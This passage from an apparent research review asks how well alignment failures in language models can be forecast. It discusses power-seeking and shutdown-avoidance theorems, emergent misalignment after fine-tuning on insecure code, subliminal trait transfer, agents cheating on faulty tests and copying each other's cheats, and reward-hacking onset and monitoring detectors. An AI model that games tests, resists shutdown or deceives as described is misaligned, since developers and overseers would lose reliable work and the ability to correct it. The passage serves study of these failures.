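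Training may never make the harmful switch. In the example with A, B and C, both rewards rank the responses in the same order, so their covariance isn't negative under any policy. By the covariance rule, lowering $\beta$ can't reduce the gold reward of the target distribution. The pair is hackable, but exact RLHF would never overoptimize it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and suggest considering how likely training is to encounter each policy. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is therefore stronger than the theorem supports.

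### Power-seeking under most reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that collects rewards as it moves between the states of an environment. They define its power in a state roughly as the most reward it could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions. An agent that has shut down has little power because it has no options left.

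Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a building with three rooms and stay in one of them forever. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and each of the four end states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. Avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18, or 75%.

In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most of the ways to reassign a given reward function's rewards to states. If the environment has the right symmetries, the action that keeps more options open is optimal under at least as many of these reassignments as the alternative. In Pac-Man, avoiding death is optimal under most reassignments if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

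The theorem counts reward functions, but developers don't choose them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that it may be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The share of reassignments that favour shutdown doesn't show whether the particular reward function a developer has written does. That share depends mainly on the environment, so it is also of little use for comparing objectives. When training rewards a single response and then ends the episode, there are no later options to preserve, so the theorem is relevant mainly to agents that act over many steps.

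Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They assume only that changing the agent's goal or another parameter can redirect its choices in enough ways, which is true of many decision-making methods.

Turner later objected to applying the original theorem to trained models, arguing that trained policies do not optimize reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin develops habits concerning rubbish and bins, but not necessarily a goal of pressing the button that delivers the reward. In 2025 Turner conceded that he had overlooked pretraining. A language model may already reason about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and RLHF may strengthen that reasoning.

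The objection is that the theorem, though valid, doesn't apply to trained models because they don't meet its condition. Even if that is right, trained models could still seek power, because an agent with a goal other than reward may need to keep running to achieve it.

### Extending the result to trained agents

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that the agent learns some goal that is consistent with its behaviour in training but may differ from the training reward. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end.

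When the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down, goals that assign the same rewards in all the training states may assign different rewards to the new ones. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, we can create another goal by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward of a new state that the agent can keep revisiting. The agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, so if it gives enough weight to the future, avoiding shutdown is optimal under the swapped goal. The swap doesn't affect behaviour in training. With $n$ such states, every goal that makes shutdown optimal has $n$ counterparts that make avoiding it optimal, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, which is 90% when $n = 9$.

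To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks uniformly at random among the compatible goals and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Both assumptions look doubtful for language models. Networks tend to treat new inputs like similar old ones, so a model that stopped when asked during training is probably more likely to stop in a new setting than a model whose goal was picked at random. Krakovna and Kramar list both among six simplifying assumptions and call for research into how likely these are to hold.

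Philosophers have also questioned how much these results predict. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges their use as evidence that AI will soon pose an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that the idea has limited value for predicting behaviour. It says the idea is likely to be more predictive if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

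According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical question. Behavioural tests alone would not settle whether the theorems apply, because a model that resists shutdown might be following an instruction to finish its task, or imitating fiction about robots. A model that complies might have no stable goal, or one of the minority of goals that favour shutdown.

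## Failures that the objective does not determine

Gilbert's ratio counts misses as well as false alarms. Some of the strangest failures of the past two years are misses, because researchers found them in trained models and nobody had derived them beforehand. These failures also support a general argument against forecasting from the objective alone. If developers use the same objective in two training runs and only one of the resulting models misbehaves, the objective can't explain the difference, and an analyst who knows only the objective has to give both runs the same forecast.

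### One loss, different outcomes

The clearest cases come from supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, training minimizes the same loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, whether $y$ is a cake recipe or a phishing email.

Even together, the objective and the dataset don't determine how a model responds to prompts outside the dataset. The average loss is lowest when the policy gives each answer to a training prompt as often as the data does, and the loss includes no other prompts. A model fine-tuned only on coding questions can therefore reach the minimum however it answers "I'm bored", much as a policy can minimize the DPO loss whatever probabilities it gives to unlabelled responses. The fine-tuned model's answer to "I'm bored" depends on the initial model and the learning dynamics.

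### Insecure code and its control

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI showed that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the training prompts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each followed by code with a security flaw that the response didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The team called this *emergent misalignment*.

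Two control datasets make the experiment relevant to forecasting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe how the three datasets differ:

| Dataset | User's request | Response | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Almost none |
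| Secure | Ordinary coding help | Secure code | Almost none |

The loss is identical in all three rows, and the first two also have the same responses. Models trained on the first two behave alike on the training task. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that the educational models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the unmodified data. A developer who tested only the models' coding would have no reason to expect only one of them to be dangerous.

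Later results weaken the contrast between training on insecure code and training on its educational version. Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials, which resembled the educational training data. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time. In Qwen2.5-14B, the contrast disappears. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

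These exceptions weaken the claim that the user's stated purpose prevents misalignment, but they strengthen the argument that the formula does not determine the outcome, because the same loss and data give different results with different initial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo became misaligned less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked for code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o but found it in few open models. Larger models were more susceptible, and so were models that started out better aligned, though the second correlation may be partly arithmetic, since a model that starts with a high score can drop further. Safety training doesn't seem to be responsible, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects in a version of GPT-4o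 that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

### What researchers expected

The researchers made the discovery by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. A model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, which prompted them to question it further.

Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers on how surprising each of many possible results would be. The list mixed the real results with plausible alternatives. In a statement that Boing Boing (2025) reproduced, team member Owain Evans wrote that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

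Mixing in alternatives was a good precaution against hindsight, because respondents couldn't simply call the known outcome obvious. A rating of surprise is still weaker evidence than a probability given in advance, and respondents didn't have to derive anything. But the survey makes it hard to argue that specialists already expected the outcome from the loss, the data or anything else.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

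In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) offered a tentative explanation two months later. An aligned assistant is unlikely to write insecure code without a warning, while a malicious one is more likely to. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the assistant slightly more malicious at each step. Becoming malicious only about code would be enough, but the dataset contains no examples of good behaviour on other topics to keep the assistant from becoming malicious there too.

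A toy model shows how one loss can treat the two datasets differently. Suppose the model acts as though a malicious author writes each response with probability $w$ and a careful author writes it otherwise. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the malicious author, and let $w'$ be the probability that this author wrote a particular training example, given its content. A gradient step on the example raises $z$ in proportion to

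$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z} \log \pi(y \mid x) = w' - w$$

Suppose $w$ starts at 0.1%, the careful author answers an ordinary request with insecure code 1% of the time, and the malicious author does so 50% of the time. Then $w'$ is 4.8%, so training makes the malicious author more likely. If a teacher asks for insecure code and both authors supply it 90% of the time, $w'$ equals $w$ and the gradient is zero. The important assumption is that one $w$ governs every topic. If the model kept a separate $w$ for coding, the malice would stay in coding.

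Later experiments fit the second half of Evans's explanation. Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. With a system prompt instruction to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. The helpful examples apparently taught the model to restrict its misbehaviour to prompts that look like code.

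Nadaf tested whether the shared $w$ has a counterpart in a real model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's activations (the vectors it computes while processing text) lay in a small set of directions that overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

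This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it does not show what they represent. With the directions removed, the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, rather than just stopping it from generalising the bad advice. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All of these results come from a single model.

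Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and treat emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization from the data. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also found that fine-tuned models misbehave more on questions that the initial model represents similarly to the training prompts, whereas models told to act evil show no consistent pattern. That comparison doesn't rule out a persona, because an instruction to be evil applies equally to every question, while a persona learned from examples could be stronger in familiar contexts.

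Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a single "misalignment direction". A model trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.5%. Removing the direction extracted from that model lowered its rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues wrote in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the cause "remains contested". They distinguish explanations based on a persona, the intent that the data implies, and the training process, and note that the evidence for each comes from different models, data and settings. Their benchmark applies one procedure to eight models and thirteen datasets and measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, so even a correct forecast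 of the rate would leave out much of what a developer needs to know.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training examples look harmless, unlike the visibly bad examples that lead to emergent misalignment. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers acquires the same preference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes how misalignment passes from teacher to student in the same way, through numbers, code or reasoning that researchers have filtered to remove any sign of misalignment.

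Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Suppose the student starts from parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher has moved from the same $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training prompts with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, its first step, with step size $\eta$, is

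$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \geq 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step, the student's step usually strengthens the trait and, to a first approximation, can't weaken it.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its number output is $a + b$, its fondness for owls is $b$, and both parameters start at zero. The teacher has $b$ raised to 1, so its number output is 1. Training a student to match that output raises both parameters equally, to $a = b = 0.5$, which gives the student half the teacher's fondness for owls. The loss would also be zero at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, where the student has no fondness for owls. In a network with different initial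 parameters, the parameters that produce the numbers might not affect its fondness for owls.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both point out that the theorem covers only a single step from the shared starting point, not the many steps of real training. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained with plain gradient descent, the method closest to the theorem, reached a low loss without acquiring the trait. Students trained to a similar loss with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step, did acquire it, provided that training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The formula, the data and the initial model therefore did not fully determine the outcome in this case.

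The training path doesn't always matter this much. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no convincing examples.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) reported subliminal learning between models with different initial parameters, including in both directions between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which have different architectures. Researchers had first thought that subliminal learning required a shared initial model, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of why it would. The result is compatible with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient for the first step, not that it is necessary. Given this result, developers can't rely on an unrelated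 teacher as a safeguard.

Cloud and colleagues published their theorem and experiments together in 2025, so the record doesn't show that the theorem came first. But the algebra is elementary, and an analyst could have done it years earlier without measuring anything. The result would have supported a useful warning that filtering a misaligned teacher's output may not protect a student that shares its initial model. To apply the warning, a developer needs to know where the data came from, which can't be determined from the loss or the text.

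### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can also change with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a single session with a model. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

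Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between working alone and in a team comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Adding that sentence to the instructions for lone agents led 30 of 68 to cheat. A fairer test of the effect of a teammate's example varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted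 cheat.

Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any cheat in the record supplies a working method. The second explanation would explain why agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation.

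Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread isn't inevitable.

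A pass-or-fail reward based on tests gives a general reason to expect some cheating, because any method of passing earns the reward. But here the same model parameters produced cheating rates of 4% and 94%, depending on a file in the working directory. To predict the cheating rate, an analyst who knew the training objective exactly would still need to know what the agents will read.

### What a gradient theory could cover

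Defenders of mathematical forecasting can reply that all this counts only against theories that leave out the data and the initial model. A gradient step on one example changes the log-probability of any other response $y'$ to any other prompt $x'$ by approximately

$$\eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Ren and Sutherland's account of DPO starts from the same idea. Here, $x$ could be a coding request, $y$ the insecure code, and $y'$ a hostile answer to a question about humans. The educational dataset has a different $x$, so it can have a different effect under the same loss. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) develops a theory of this kind for subliminal learning, first for a single step from a shared initial model and then for many steps.

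Nadaf's measurements show that the approach is promising but not yet reliable. For 69% of the groups of test questions, the first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers over aligned ones more strongly than the first step on the educational version did. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. After Nadaf adjusted for step size, a step on ordinary, harmless conversations favoured misaligned answers more consistently than a step on either dataset. An analyst who looked only at the sign of the first step's effect would have raised a false alarm about ordinary chat data.

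The reply is probably right in principle, but it means that these failures can't be forecast from the objective alone, because someone has to compute gradients in the actual model on the actual data. The analyst also has to choose $x'$ and $y'$, and before February 2025 few people would have thought to check coding data for its effect on opinions about Hitler. Forecasters now try to predict emergent misalignment before training, as in *Alignment Forecasting*, but they know what to look for because Betley and colleagues found it by accident.

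The same-loss argument doesn't apply to comparisons between different formulas on the same data, such as DPO with IPO or GRPO with Dr. GRPO. It also doesn't rule out forecasts like Azar and colleagues', which need only a simple fact about the data. In emergent misalignment, however, the relevant fact seems to be what the examples imply about whoever wrote them, and no term in the loss measures that.

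## Forecasts that also use the data, the model or small trial runs

With the same loss, whether emergent misalignment occurs depends on the training examples and the initial model, so a forecaster who can inspect both should do better than one who knows only the loss. *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026) measured how much better, using more than 5,000 questions about fine-tuning runs.

### A benchmark of fine-tuning runs

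The benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as sycophancy, deception and resisting shutdown. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure noticeably more common. Ten datasets have a deliberate flaw in one subject area, such as writing advice that follows the letter of a marking scheme at the expense of the essay. Six contain accurate answers on subjects like astronomy. The other sixteen are samples of ordinary training data, ten of them with 10% to 50% bad examples mixed in.

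To measure a failure, the researchers asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. One of the four options in each question shows the failure. They counted the failure as *emerged* if the model chose that option more often after fine-tuning, and the increase was both statistically significant across the 200 questions and larger than a threshold based on the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The threshold is the average drift plus a multiple of its standard deviation. For example, if harmless data raised a model's sycophancy by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a multiple of 3 would give a threshold of 1.1 points.

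The researchers held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets, so every test question paired new data with a model stronger than any the forecaster had learned from. The behaviour emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%. That rate depends on the mix of flawed and harmless datasets, so it isn't an estimate for fine-tuning in general.

The main measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a random case that emerged than to a random case that didn't, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5 on average. With $95 \times 331 = 31{,}445$ pairs to compare, a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks about 25,000 correctly.

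Frontier language models did badly when the researchers simply prompted them for a probability, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. The prompt included 100 training examples, the definition of the failure and a description of the target model. Giving two of the models up to 350 examples didn't help. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

### What reading the data adds

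The researchers' best forecaster breaks the problem into four numbers:

- $\alpha$, how often the failure emerged in earlier runs;
- $\gamma$, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, as scored by language models that sample and search the data;
- $B$, the highest such score for any of the 16 failures;
- $b$, how often the target model shows the failure before fine-tuning.

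A logistic regression combines them. With each number measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted probability $p$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b$$

The forecast probability is 12% for an average case and 48% when $\gamma$ and $B$ are both one standard deviation above average. The two scores are almost perfectly correlated, so the minus sign on $\gamma$ doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure are safer. Leaving $\gamma$ out makes no real difference to the forecasts.

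This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a balanced accuracy of 69.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on cases that emerged and cases that didn't. This corresponds to a Peirce score of about $2 \times 0.697 - 1 = 0.39$, compared with 0.52 for Finley's tornado forecasts.

Refitting the forecaster with fewer inputs shows which inputs its success depends on. The score in the last row is slightly below 0.801 because the researchers fitted these versions to less data.

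| Information used | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within one type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| How often the failure usually emerges | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Also the model's rate before fine-tuning | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| Also the reading of the dataset | 0.797 | 0.792 |

Some failures emerge far more often than others, so past frequencies alone rank the cases fairly well. But a developer can't use them to tell which of two datasets is more likely to cause deception, because the predicted risk is the same for both. Reading the data helps with that choice, but not with predicting which of several models will react worst to a given dataset. The only input that differs between models, $b$, is a weak predictor. This is a serious gap because particular combinations of model and dataset accounted for up to 40% of the variation in the training runs.

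The benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and quiz answers are a rough proxy for misbehaviour in conversation. To test the link, the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious rows from an ordinary chat dataset. Models trained on the filtered data usually chose fewer misaligned options, although for GPT-4.1, removing the same number of rows at random worked better. In simulated conversations of up to 30 turns, a judge model rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.91 with filtering and 2.95 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

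### Why the objective alone would score 0.5

Every run in the benchmark minimized the same kind of loss on example responses, so an analyst who knows only the objective has to give all 426 cases the same probability. Identical forecasts give an AUROC of 0.5 and a Peirce score of zero. The best constant forecast, 22%, would have a Brier score of 0.173, compared with 0.134 for the combined forecaster (lower is better).

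This follows from the benchmark's design. If a benchmark mixed supervised fine-tuning with DPO and GRPO, the analyst could use the differences between their formulas, and would probably score well above 0.5 on questions about guessing or response length.

### What the untrained model already shows

Reading the data can't reveal a trait hidden in harmless-looking examples, as in subliminal learning. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such traits in the model's activations instead. They ran the untrained model on the dataset, averaged its activations at the last token of each example, and added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite when asked for one.

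| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and GPT-4o's reading of the data detected none of these shifts. The new method got the direction right in three cases out of four, but badly underestimated the shift towards Reagan. The researchers also tried several multiples and reported the best result. In one set of tests, multiples of 1 and 2 raised the preference for Reagan, while 3 usually pushed it below its starting point. By Worrall's check, a forecast earns little credit if the outcome helped to set its free parameter, so even the successes deserve less credit.

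Li and colleagues asked the narrower question of which prompts elicit harmful answers once a model has emergent misalignment. For each of 822 user prompts, they measured how far the initial model's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

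The pattern is clear, but the reported correlation probably overstates its strength. Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the network layer with the best correlation. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a few random tokens to a prompt, even though these additions changed the answers considerably. More fundamentally, the distance depends only on the training prompts, so it is the same whether a dataset answers a set of coding requests with secure or insecure code. The method can therefore suggest which questions to test, but it can't show whether the data are dangerous.

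Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) predicted harmlessness scores for individual questions. They summarized the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning as 150 numbers, then fitted a regression from those numbers to the fine-tuned model's scores. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation, so the initial model contains a good deal of information about which questions will go wrong. But fitting the regression requires fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers first, so this isn't yet a forecast for a new run. The study also covers only two closely related models and two datasets. CHES is closer to what a developer needs because it ranks preference pairs before any DPO training.

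### Small trial runs

A developer can also run a small training trial and use the results to make a forecast. When the prompted forecasters in *Alignment Forecasting* had results from weaker models trained on the same data, their AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used trial runs to forecast the onset of cheating in reinforcement learning. They trained models on programming problems whose grading had a known loophole, and defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole. The reward favoured cheating in every run, but the onset also depended on model size, learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled for each. The initial cheating rate didn't reliably predict the onset, since a model that cheated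 more at the start sometimes reached it later.

For each problem, their simulator stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of answers and then updates the probabilities. A cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on others. The researchers fitted the update rules to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast the median onset for eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The error averaged 11.3%, or about 23 steps if the true onset is step 200. Estimating the median from five real runs of the recipe itself gave a larger error, 23.5%, because the onset varies so much between repeated runs.

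Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose a new order for the same problems, and training lasted 96.6% longer before cheating took over. Their experiments all used a shared pool of problems and a loophole they already knew about and could detect automatically. Gao and colleagues similarly extrapolated their best-of-$n$ curve from a failure they could already measure.

Trial runs can also give false reassurance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models had on average completed 93% of their learning on the insecure-code task before emergent misalignment appeared. A developer who stopped a trial once the model had learned the task could easily miss the misalignment.

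Checking the full run during training avoids that problem, but the developer needs a threshold for stopping. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested detectors on saved checkpoints from 24 runs. One detector ranked every dangerous checkpoint of a Mistral model above every safe one (AUROC 1.000), yet raised a false alarm on all 45 safe ones. For a Qwen model its AUROC was 0.993, but it missed all eight dangerous checkpoints. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a detector can score almost perfectly and still have its threshold in the wrong place for a particular model.

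### The objective as a remedy

In one experiment, however, the objective seems to matter more than the data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce known failures. For sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, they repeated the search under different restrictions, with at least 150 proposed methods each time. They scored each method by what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed.

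| What the agents could use | Best method's score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data unchanged | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| Any training method | 26.4% |

The KL term trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Adding this term quadrupled the best score, but allowing more freedom over the data did not improve it. The last row is a less clean comparison because most methods in that search also changed the model's activations directly, usually to make the frozen copy less sycophantic.

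These results come from one failure, one small model and one search per row. The scoring also exaggerates the contrast because it uses the geometric mean over several benchmarks, which a single bad result drags down. The best method using public data closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark and 1.5% on another. For those two alone, the geometric mean is 7.8%, while the ordinary average is 21%.

Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't conflict with the forecasting benchmark, which has the same first author. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time after training on harmless data under either of two objectives. After training on flawed data, it misbehaves 30% of the time under the first objective and 5% under the second. A developer who has to use flawed data should switch to the second objective. But a forecaster who knows only that a run uses the first objective can't tell whether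 to expect 1% or 30%. Changing the objective can therefore reduce misbehaviour, but a forecast has to use something that differs between the runs it compares, such as the data.

The agents found out how well each method worked by training models and scoring them. They did not derive the benefit of the KL term from its formula either.

### Cost and reach

| Evidence | Cost | What it can forecast | Main gap |
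|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Algebra | Effects of changing the objective | Runs that share an objective |
| Reading the data | Language-model calls, plus results from past runs | Which datasets raise a known failure | Hidden traits, differences between models |
| Activations before training | Access to the model's weights and some computing time | Direction of a shift, or where it will appear | Size of the shift |
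| Small trial runs | Several real training runs | Timing, and which recipes are riskier | Failures that appear late or only in larger models |

The table simplifies how much work these methods take. The forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* needs little computation to read a new dataset, but it learned its weights from 154 earlier fine-tuning runs. Wang and colleagues' method took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning, so a developer with a small model might as well fine-tune it and check the result. SimHack uses only ten reference runs, but building and testing the method took 325 runs and about 9,000 GPU hours. Analysing the objective algebraically takes almost no computation by comparison, and it can be done before anyone has chosen a dataset.

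All these methods also need someone to say which failure to look for. The $B$ score might loosen that requirement, because datasets that scored high on it tended to cause many kinds of failure at once. The researchers propose hiding some failure types from the forecaster during training, then checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.
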